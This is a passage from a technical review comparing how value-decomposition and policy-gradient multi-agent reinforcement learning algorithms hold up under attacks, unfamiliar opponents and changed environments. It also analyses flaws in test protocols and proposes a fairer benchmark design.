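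So DOP acts like a policy-gradient algorithm but has a decomposed value function and reuses old experience, as QMIX does. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) lists it under methods that combine value decomposition with policy gradients. DOP's lead over COMA may support value decomposition as much as policy gradients.

### The order changes against fixed opponents

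StarCraft+ also has a mixed mode, in which one algorithm trains for 2 million steps against nine fixed opponents. Eight are teams already trained with the eight algorithms, and the ninth is the game's built-in AI. Each game is against one of these opponents, chosen at random.

DOP came first again, and its average win rate over ten maps reached about 80 per cent. But the value-based algorithms did better overall than the other two policy-based ones, FOP and COMA. On 5m_vs_6m, no algorithm won more than half its games. On MMM2, where ten units face twelve, DOP and VDN did best.

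Studies that use only the built-in AI disagree about DOP. Wang, Han and colleagues report that DOP clearly outperformed the leading value-based methods. In *ReMIX* (2023), QMIX and QPLEX learned better policies than DOP and FOP on three of SMAC's hardest maps. The first paper introduces DOP and the second a refinement of QMIX, and each paper's results favour the family its own algorithm belongs to. StarCraft+ promotes none of the eight algorithms, which is a reason to give its results more weight. The evidence that COMA is weak is more consistent, since Rashid and colleagues also found it well behind independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX.

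Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested finished teams. Teams from the paired and mixed modes fought teams that had trained only against the built-in AI, and won more often. The paired-mode teams did slightly better than the mixed-mode teams, perhaps partly because paired training lasted five times as long. The reported results combine all eight algorithms, so they show the benefit of varied opponents but can't be used to rank the algorithms.

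### Training for the worst plausible environment

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues study changes in the environment's dynamics that are not caused by an attacker. They consider a set of possible environments close to the training one and value each joint action by its result in the worst of them. If each agent plans for the worst case separately, their combined actions may not be the best choice for the team's worst case.

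Their example has two agents, two actions and two possible environments:

| Agent 1's action, agent 2's action | Value in environment A | Value in environment B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In each environment, the team's value is the sum of the agents' individual values, as in VDN. Agent 1's actions 1 and 2 are worth 0 and 0.3 in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 in B. Agent 2's are worth 0.7 and 0.4 in A, and 0.5 and 0.6 in B. In the cautious team, both agents should choose the same action, which guarantees 0.7. But if each agent judges an action by its lower value across the two environments, agent 1 compares 0 with 0.1 and picks action 2, while agent 2 compares 0.5 with 0.4 and picks action 1. Together they are guaranteed only 0.6.

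Qu and colleagues therefore extend the individual-global-max principle. Their condition, DrIGM, requires the actions that each agent cautiously chooses on its own to form the joint action with the best worst case. They prove that the condition holds if all agents base their values on one shared worst case for the team.

In this example, neither environment can be that shared worst case. The individual values from A lead to actions 2 and 1, and those from B lead to actions 1 and 2, but both pairs are wrong. The paper's solution takes one agent's values from A and the other's from B, so it is not a shared worst case either. The theory allows the environment to be at its worst for each joint action separately, which gives the last column of the table. But agent 1's better action in that column depends on what agent 2 does, so neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the column exactly. Taking the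 worst case for each joint action can therefore produce a table that does not decompose, even when the table for every possible environment does.

### Retraining VDN, QMIX and QTRAN

Qu and colleagues train cautious teams by keeping the networks of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN and changing the learning target. QTRAN learns the team value in a separate network and trains the sum of the individual values, plus a correction, to equal the team value for the best joint action and to be at least as high as the team value for each other joint action.

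One version assumes that with probability $\rho$ anything could happen next. If the worst possible future is worth zero, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\, Q_{tot}(\text{next situation})$$

The other version, based on total variation, moves up to $\rho$ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst. Suppose the next situation is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The ordinary estimate is 7. The first version lowers it to $0.8 \times 7 = 5.6$, and the second to $0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$.

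The first version is the same as ordinary training with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective discount factor is about 0.897, so any gain could equally come from planning less far ahead.

The main test is heating and cooling a building, with one agent for each zone. The reward penalizes energy use and missing the target temperature, so it is never positive. Both versions assume that zero is the worst possible future reward, but in this test it is the best. Shrinking an expected penalty from 100 to 90 therefore makes the future look better, so the first version is not cautious here unless the training code shifts the rewards.

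All teams trained on data from Tucson. The table shows their scores in a later season, first in Tucson and then in New York, averaged over five training runs. A score of 1 would mean no penalty.

| Test | Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, later season | Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| Tucson, later season | First version | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| Tucson, later season | Total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
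| New York, later season | Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| New York, later season | First version | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| New York, later season | Total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

With ordinary training, QTRAN ranks last in Tucson and first in New York. The task and the algorithms are the same, so a larger change of climate was enough to reverse the ranking. The total-variation version raised every score, but in New York only VDN's gain clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. QMIX gained 0.042, but each of its two scores has a standard error of about 0.05.

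The effect of robust training also depends on the algorithm. GroupDR, an earlier method that trains on several climates, raised VDN's score in New York to 0.624 but lowered QMIX's to 0.383 and QTRAN's to 0.520.

Qu and colleagues also tested VDN and QMIX on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, with noise in the enemies' apparent positions. Small values of $\rho$ improved both algorithms' win rates, but large values lowered them by making the teams too cautious. Qu and colleagues did not test any policy-gradient algorithms on either task.

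### QMIX and MAPPO against unfamiliar opponents

Comparing the two families requires testing both against the same opponents. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended SMAC with mixed enemy scripts and self-play. *SLICR* (2026) builds on *SMAC-Hard* with frozen teams trained by VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, but uses those teams only as opponents.

The comparison comes from *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026), which used SMAX, a faster version of SMAC. The study created 189 kinds of opponent by varying how the enemy moves, picks targets and shoots, and how far away it starts. Teams trained against 3, 10 or 30 of these opponents, then faced both the ones they had trained against and unseen ones. The study used five maps, with eight training runs per map, and tuned QMIX and MAPPO with the same search method.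 The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Opponents in training / unseen | QMIX, familiar | MAPPO, familiar | QMIX, unseen | MAPPO, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 63.7 | 75.7 | 61.5 | 66.5 |
| 10 / 5 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 16.8 | 19.7 |
| 30 / 10 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 23.4 | 17.2 |
| Overall | 58.1 | 61.0 | 33.9 | 34.5 |

Overall, the two algorithms perform almost equally well against unseen opponents. Their averages differ by 0.6 points, and each has a standard error of about 3. Which algorithm does better also changes with the number of training opponents. Testing 120 trained teams per algorithm gives much better evidence than comparing one or two teams, though it cannot rule out a difference of a few points.

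Performance drops sharply from familiar to unseen opponents partly because the unseen ones are harder. In the middle row, the training set includes one enemy that never shoots and three that move at random, while all five unseen enemies shoot and none moves at random. Both algorithms faced the same sets, so the difference in difficulty doesn't bias the comparison between them.

QMIX has a clearer advantage over MAPPO in *SMACv2*, where the randomised battles come from the same distribution in training and testing. QMIX strongly outperformed MAPPO in two scenarios, one with 20 units a side and one with 10 against 11. Final results were similar in the other scenarios. MAPPO might have caught up with more computing time.

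How agents were trained again mattered more than the choice between QMIX and MAPPO. Kim and colleagues propose LEICA, which builds on MAPPO and rewards agents for making changes that influence the opponent's later responses, such as moving to a position that draws the opponent in. LEICA won 59.5 per cent of games against unseen opponents, 25 percentage points more than MAPPO.

### Random opponents and random teammates

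Kim and colleagues also replaced some of either the opponents' or the team's actions with random ones. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, of MAPPO teams trained against ten kinds of opponent. Without random actions, these teams won 53.7 per cent of games against familiar opponents and 19.7 per cent against unseen ones.

| Share of random actions | Opponents random, familiar | Own team random, familiar | Opponents random, unseen | Own team random, unseen |
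|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.8 | 52.2 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| 20% | 64.0 | 39.6 | 55.4 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 95.6 | 29.4 | 93.1 | 0.0 |

MAPPO wins nearly every game when its opponents act at random 40 per cent of the time, but loses most or all games when its own agents do. Random actions make an opponent weaker as well as less predictable, so a high win rate against such opponents does not show that a team can withstand faults in its own agents.

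At 10 per cent, MAPPO's win rate against familiar opponents fell by half, which is odd because slightly random opponents should be easier to beat. The teams may have learned to rely on exactly how those opponents behave. Their win rate rose slightly against unseen opponents, whose behaviour they had not learned.

Training a team to withstand disturbed actions did not prepare it for new opponents either. M3PPO, a variant of MAPPO that trains against harmful changes to agents' actions, won 15.3 per cent of games against unseen opponents, compared with 34.5 per cent for ordinary MAPPO. M3PPO also uses a different kind of critic, so the defence may not be the only cause of its lower win rate. The result fits the large study of MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, in which robustness to disturbed actions was a poor predictor of robustness to a changed environment.

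## How differences in test protocol limit the comparison

The table lists six tests, each comparing two or more algorithms. Guo and colleagues built MARLSafe, Lee and colleagues designed Wolfpack, and Li and colleagues ran the large study of control tasks. The interaction-breaking attack comes from *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Andam and colleagues designed Align, and Kim and colleagues tested teams against unseen opponents.

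| Test | Algorithms | Environment | What changes | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Training runs and test games | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLSafe | QMIX, MAPPO | SMAC, 2 maps | Observations, rewards or one agent's actions | White-box for observations, black-box otherwise | $\epsilon = 0.05$; top 10% of rewards; one agent all game | Runs not stated; 32 games | Win rate, reward, losses on each side |
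| Wolfpack | VDN, QMIX, QPLEX | SMAC, 6 maps | Actions | The team's own value functions | 4 or 8 steps per game | 5 runs stated; 100 games | Win rate |
| Large control study | MADDPG, MAPPO, HAPPO | 18 control tasks | Observations, actions or environment | From none to white-box | 0.1 for all agents, 0.2 for one | 5 runs | Return |
| Interaction-breaking | QMIX, MAPPO | SMAC, 6 maps for QMIX and 3 for MAPPO | Observations and actions together | Models trained on the team's play | Hidden numbers per agent; chance of a forced action | 5 runs stated | Win rate |
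| Align | QMIX, MAPPO | 16 foraging and SMAC tasks | Observations | Recorded observations | $\epsilon$ up to 0.2 in SMAC, 0.75 in foraging | 50 games per task | Share of return lost |
| Unseen opponents | QMIX, MAPPO | SMAX, 5 maps | The opponent's behaviour | No attacker | Opponents left out of training | 8 runs per map | Win rate |

### Which results can stand side by side

Comparisons are safest within a row, where the algorithms usually share tasks and budget. QMIX and MAPPO appear together in four rows. VDN and QPLEX appear only in the Wolfpack row, and MADDPG and HAPPO appear only in the row for the control study.

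Comparing VDN with HAPPO requires combining results from three studies. Wolfpack compares VDN with QMIX under forced actions in StarCraft, MARLSafe compares QMIX with MAPPO mainly under false observations, and the control study compares MAPPO with HAPPO on robot hands, drones, traffic and power networks. These results can't be combined into a ranking, because robustness to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another.

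Two rows do allow a direct check. The Wolfpack and interaction-breaking studies, run by largely the same team, both tested undefended QMIX on the same six maps under EGA and Wolfpack. The table shows QMIX's win rates in per cent.

| Map | EGA, Wolfpack study | EGA, later study | Wolfpack, Wolfpack study | Wolfpack, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 66.5 | 62.5 | 31.0 | 38.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 72.4 | 71.9 | 84.4 | 66.7 |
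| 2s3z | 54.0 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| 8m | 71.2 | 70.8 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| 1c3s5z | 83.0 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 52.7 |
| MMM | 70.6 | 65.6 | 10.4 | 29.5 |
| Average | 69.6 | 68.1 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The averages agree to within 2 points, but under Wolfpack the results for individual maps differ by up to 19 points, which is more than the 11-point gap between VDN and QPLEX in the original study. Agreement between different research groups can be much worse, as it was for Yuan and colleagues' EGA results.

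Studies can also use the same name for different attacks. On 3m, QMIX won 69.6 per cent of games under the random attack in the Wolfpack study and 45.0 per cent under the random attack in the later study. The Wolfpack study's attack replaces actions, while the later study's attack also adds noise to observations.

### Attacks that depend on the victim's values

An attack that reads the victim's action values can be weak simply because those values are unreliable. Their scale matters too. Wolfpack decides whether to strike now with the formula

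$$P(\text{attack now}) = \frac{e^{\Delta_0/T}}{\sum_{l=0}^{19} e^{\Delta_l/T}}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the predicted loss of team value if the attack begins $l$ steps from now, and $T$ controls how strongly the attacker prefers the most damaging moment. Lee and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5.

Suppose the predicted loss is 1 for an attack now and 0.5 for an attack at any of the next 19 steps. The attacker has a 12.5 per cent chance of striking now. If the victim's network inflates all these losses to twice their size, the chance rises to 28 per cent. An algorithm that rates poor actions far below good ones therefore faces better-timed attacks, even if the poor actions do no more harm in the game.

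Lee and colleagues chose $T$ and the other attack settings in experiments with QMIX and reused them for VDN and QPLEX. Separate tuning might have produced stronger attacks on those two algorithms.

### Budgets have no exchange rate

Even the same $\epsilon$ can allow very different amounts of damage. An agent's observation contains 30 numbers on 3m and 162 on 1c3s5z. If a score changes by 0.5 when any one of these numbers changes by 1, changing them all by 0.05 can shift the score by 0.75 on 3m and by 4.05 on 1c3s5z. The interaction-breaking attack alters fewer numbers but sets them to zero, so a single number can change by its entire range.

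An action attack with a fixed probability replaces more actions in longer episodes. When Li and colleagues attack the whole team, they replace each agent's action with a probability of 0.1 at each step. That is about 8 replaced actions per robot hand in an 80-step episode and about 160 per drone in a 1,600-step episode.

Wolfpack allows a fixed number of attacked steps, so a team that wins quickly has a larger share of its game disrupted. When actions are instead replaced with a fixed probability, a slower team has more of them replaced. The type of attack budget can therefore favour one algorithm over another if one produces faster teams.

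No formula converts a false observation into an equivalent number of forced actions. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each attack at several budgets and comparing the algorithms at each budget.

### Unequal skill and nearly saturated maps

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) found large discrepancies between the QMIX results that different papers reported for the same StarCraft maps. On MMM2, the environment version and the length of training explained part of the variation, but differences remained even between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they mentioned.

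Unequal tuning also makes the comparison less reliable, since hyperparameters can matter more than the choice of algorithm. It is also unclear what counts as equal training. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the same computing budget for tuning every algorithm, but ten times as many training steps for on-policy algorithms such as MAPPO as for off-policy ones. That may be fair for comparing ordinary performance, but the extra experience could itself make MAPPO more robust.

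Easy maps do not solve the problem, because algorithms that win nearly every game can still differ in skill. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best reported win rates were at or near 100 per cent on most of the 14 popular SMAC maps they examined.

Scores at a ceiling can hide differences between algorithms. In MARLSafe's results on the 11m map without an attack, QMIX and MAPPO had identical win rates, rewards and kills, but QMIX lost an average of 2.00 Marines per game and MAPPO lost 2.81. QMIX had the larger safety margin in ordinary play, so a larger margin can't explain MAPPO's lead under false observations on that map.

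The choice of maps can also change a ranking. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, in which QMIX outperformed VDN over 14 maps. When they picked just two easy, two medium and two hard maps, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

The Wolfpack results are just as sensitive to the choice of maps. The six maps divide into three pairs, and a different algorithm has the highest average win rate under Wolfpack on each pair.

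| Maps | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z | 72.8% | 62.1% | 47.3% |
| 3m and 1c3s5z | 38.0% | 45.1% | 26.9% |
| 8m and MMM | 21.5% | 10.9% | 25.4% |

I chose these pairs after seeing the results, which is exactly what a fixed list of maps would prevent.

### Final or selected teams

During training, researchers usually save the team at regular intervals. They can then test either the last saved version, called the final checkpoint, or the best one. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the best, because that is the version most people would use. To reduce the effect of luck, they retest it over 320 games instead of the usual 32.

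Their rule selects checkpoints by ordinary performance, which is a poor guide to robustness once a map is saturated. If ten checkpoints all win every game, the rule gives no good basis for choosing between them, although they may differ greatly under attack. Li and colleagues found that robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off. Their own early-stopping rule takes robustness into account, so its results instead show how robust a team can be if its developers already know which disturbances to expect.

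A study can reasonably test either the final teams from training or teams selected for robustness. But algorithms in a study that selects for robustness will tend to look more robust than those in a study that tests final teams.

### Four measures, two rankings

Let $U$ be a team's win rate without an attack and $A_k$ its win rate under attack $k$. Four measures of robustness are in use or easy to compute:

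- The win rate under attack is $A_k$.
- The points lost are $U - A_k$.
- The share retained is $A_k / U$.
- The worst case over several attacks is the lowest $A_k$.

Suppose algorithm X wins 90 per cent of games normally, 60 per cent with false observations and 15 per cent with forced actions. Algorithm Y wins 40, 20 and 18 per cent under the same conditions. The first three rows below use the results with false observations.

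| Measure | X | Y | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate under attack | 60% | 20% | X |
| Points lost | 30 | 20 | Y |
| Share retained | 66.7% | 50.0% | X |
| Worst case | 15% | 18% | Y |

Such a reversal occurred on 1c3s5z. Under Wolfpack, QMIX won more games than VDN, but it lost more percentage points and retained a smaller share of its original win rate, because VDN started from a much lower win rate.

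The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a team to deploy under a known threat needs the win rate under attack, because a weak team's win rate can drop only slightly and still be low. Someone asking whether an algorithm makes teams fragile needs to separate fragility from ordinary skill. If the teams have the same win rate without an attack, the first three measures always rank them in the same order, which is a strong reason to match skill before testing.

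The share retained also fails for returns without a natural zero. In one of the particle tasks used to test AdapAM, the attack lowered QMIX's return from −547 to −1,059, and dividing the second number by the first gives a nonsensical 194 per cent. Adding 2,000 to both returns gives 65 per cent, and adding 1,100 gives 7 per cent, although the team's behaviour is the same. A fixed low score $L$ and high score $H$ for each task avoid this:

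$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{A_k - L}{H - L}$$

A worst-case score partly reflects bad luck, because it is the lowest of several noisy results. Li and colleagues report the worst of 50 games with altered environments. If returns follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 50 is on average about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. A team with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 would have a worst score of about 89, while a team with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20 would have a worst score of about 55. MAPPO and HAPPO could be at a disadvantage if they still sample their actions during the test, because sampling adds variation.

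Averaging many games for each altered environment before taking the minimum would reduce the problem, as would replaying the apparent worst case in new games. This can take many games. A test with the usual 80 per cent power needs about 2,400 games per team to distinguish X's worst case of 15 per cent from Y's of 18 per cent in the example above.

### A protocol for ordinary performance

Gorsane and colleagues based their protocol on 75 cooperative MARL papers accepted at conferences between 2016 and 2022. One third of the papers had no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often they evaluated the teams or how many games each evaluation contained, and the number of training runs followed no clear standard. About 40 per cent of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter.

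Their default protocol has these parts:

- Off-policy algorithms train for 2 million steps and on-policy algorithms for 20 million.
- Each algorithm has ten independent training runs per task.
- An evaluation of 32 games takes place every 10,000 steps, and the best policy then plays 320 games.
- Researchers report returns as well as win rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.
- They publish all settings, code details, computing requirements and raw results.

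The protocol summarises results across several tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight training runs score 0, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70. The ordinary mean is 56. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle four scores, 63, so the one failed run has little influence on it.

A stratified bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty. A program draws ten runs at random from the ten available for each task, allowing repeats, then recalculates the interquartile mean over all tasks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. This interval reflects differences between training runs, which repeated games with a single team cannot measure.

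The robustness studies from 2025 and 2026 adopt little of this protocol. Lee and colleagues and the interaction-breaking study report means and standard deviations over five runs, and neither cites the protocol. Li and colleagues also use five runs but publish their code and results. These three studies show that the protocol has not become standard for evaluating attacks, but they can't show how widely researchers follow it for ordinary performance.

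The protocol also needs changes before it can serve that purpose. It has no rules for the attacker's knowledge, budget or training. Its bootstrap covers differences between trained teams but not between learned attackers, and two attackers trained against the same team may differ in strength.

The interquartile mean can hide the failures that a robustness test should find. With ten runs on each of six maps, it drops the lowest 15 of 60 scores. If an algorithm collapses on one map, all ten of its scores there may be dropped. The protocol's performance profiles are more useful because they show the share of runs above each score, including very low ones.

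The protocol normalises scores on each task using the lowest and highest scores among the compared algorithms, so adding one very fragile algorithm would make the differences between the others look smaller. Fixed reference scores would avoid this.

### What shared suites standardise

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common way to add disturbances to more than 60 tasks. Separate modules can alter the state or reward an agent observes, the action it takes, and the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and they can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. A large language model can also act as the attacker by reading the task description, current state and reward and returning a false state.

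Twelve of the tasks are cooperative and come from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where a disturbance might disable one leg of a four-legged robot. The baselines include MAPPO and independent PPO but no value-decomposition algorithms such as VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, which would need modification for these continuous tasks.

Gu and colleagues standardise where a disturbance enters, but not how strong the attack is. Their interface accepts any algorithm as the attacker, so two studies could use the same suite and still run attacks of very different strength.

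In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) standardise more of the evaluation. Their library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 ordinary ones. For every disturbance, they record its source, the quantity it changes, its type, its size, how often it changes and the random seed, so others can recreate it. They train each algorithm, freeze its policy and then test all policies on the same grid, with five training runs and 20 paired games per condition. They calculate scores using fixed reference returns for each task.

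The whole benchmark covers 273 combinations of disturbance and size. The robust algorithms outscored the ordinary ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 under the most severe. A method did not reliably perform best under the disturbance it was designed for.

One robot task also shows why a single score is not enough. Two methods each scored 99.6 per cent at opening a drawer, but one stayed within the robot's joint limits in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

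The library offers a useful test design for cooperative teams but no results on them. Its algorithms and tasks all involve single agents, so they do not cover attacks on one teammate, traitors or broken coordination. Each algorithm also keeps its own training procedure and budget, so Chen and colleagues do not match the algorithms' skill before the test.

### A design for a fair test

A fair comparison could use three value-decomposition algorithms (VDN, QMIX and QPLEX) and three policy-gradient algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO). Testing them on three five-against-five SMACv2 scenarios and two foraging tasks would avoid relying on a single environment. These tasks need discrete actions, so the comparison would need a discrete-action version of MADDPG. The researchers should settle on the algorithms and tasks before they see any results under attack.

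Each algorithm gets the same computing budget for tuning, without attacks. To compare the algorithms at similar skill levels, the researchers set a target for each task and use each algorithm's first checkpoint that reaches it. In SMACv2 the target could be a win rate of 45 per cent, which undefended QMIX reached in all three scenarios. A fresh set of 320 games would check that the skill levels are similar, with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Since nobody would normally deploy a deliberately undertrained team, the researchers should also attack the final checkpoints and report those results separately.

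Every team then faces the same five disturbances:

| Disturbance | What it needs to know about the team | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| One agent stands still | Nothing | The whole game |
| Random actions | Nothing | 2, 5 or 10% of all the agents' actions |
| Noise that adds or subtracts exactly $\epsilon$ | Nothing | $\epsilon$ = 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10 |
| A trained observation attack | Recorded play and rewards | The same three values of $\epsilon$ |
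| A trained traitor | Recorded play and rewards | One agent for the whole game |

The first three are identical for every algorithm. The other two have to learn, so they need equal training effort against every team. For each team, the researchers train three attackers of each kind, using the same number of training steps and trying the same number of settings. They keep the most damaging one, provided that doubling its training does not increase the damage, and measure its effect in new games.

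Five training runs per algorithm and task would be too few, and twenty would be a sensible minimum. In the Wolfpack study, the standard deviation of QMIX's win rate under attack was between 12 and 14 points on three of the six maps. With a standard deviation of 12, a comparison of two algorithms on one task can reliably detect a difference of about 21 points with five runs each, 15 with ten and 11 with twenty.

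The main result would be the worst case, defined in advance as the lowest win rate (or success rate in foraging) across the five disturbances at the middle budget. The researchers should measure it again in new games and show all twenty runs, so that readers can see whether a few teams collapsed. Their bootstrap should resample both the teams and the attackers trained against them. Pairing games by starting position would save time, because it removes some of the chance differences between teams.

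The design requires 600 trained teams (six algorithms on five tasks, with twenty runs each) and 3,600 attackers if the observation attack is trained only at the middle budget. This is a large project but a feasible one, since Li and colleagues' own formula implies 3,060 trained teams.

Even this test would be stronger evidence about the six algorithms than about the two families. If family made no difference and every order were equally likely, there would still be a 1 in 10 chance that all three algorithms in one family finished ahead of all three in the other. With a fourth algorithm in each family, the chance would fall to 1 in 35.
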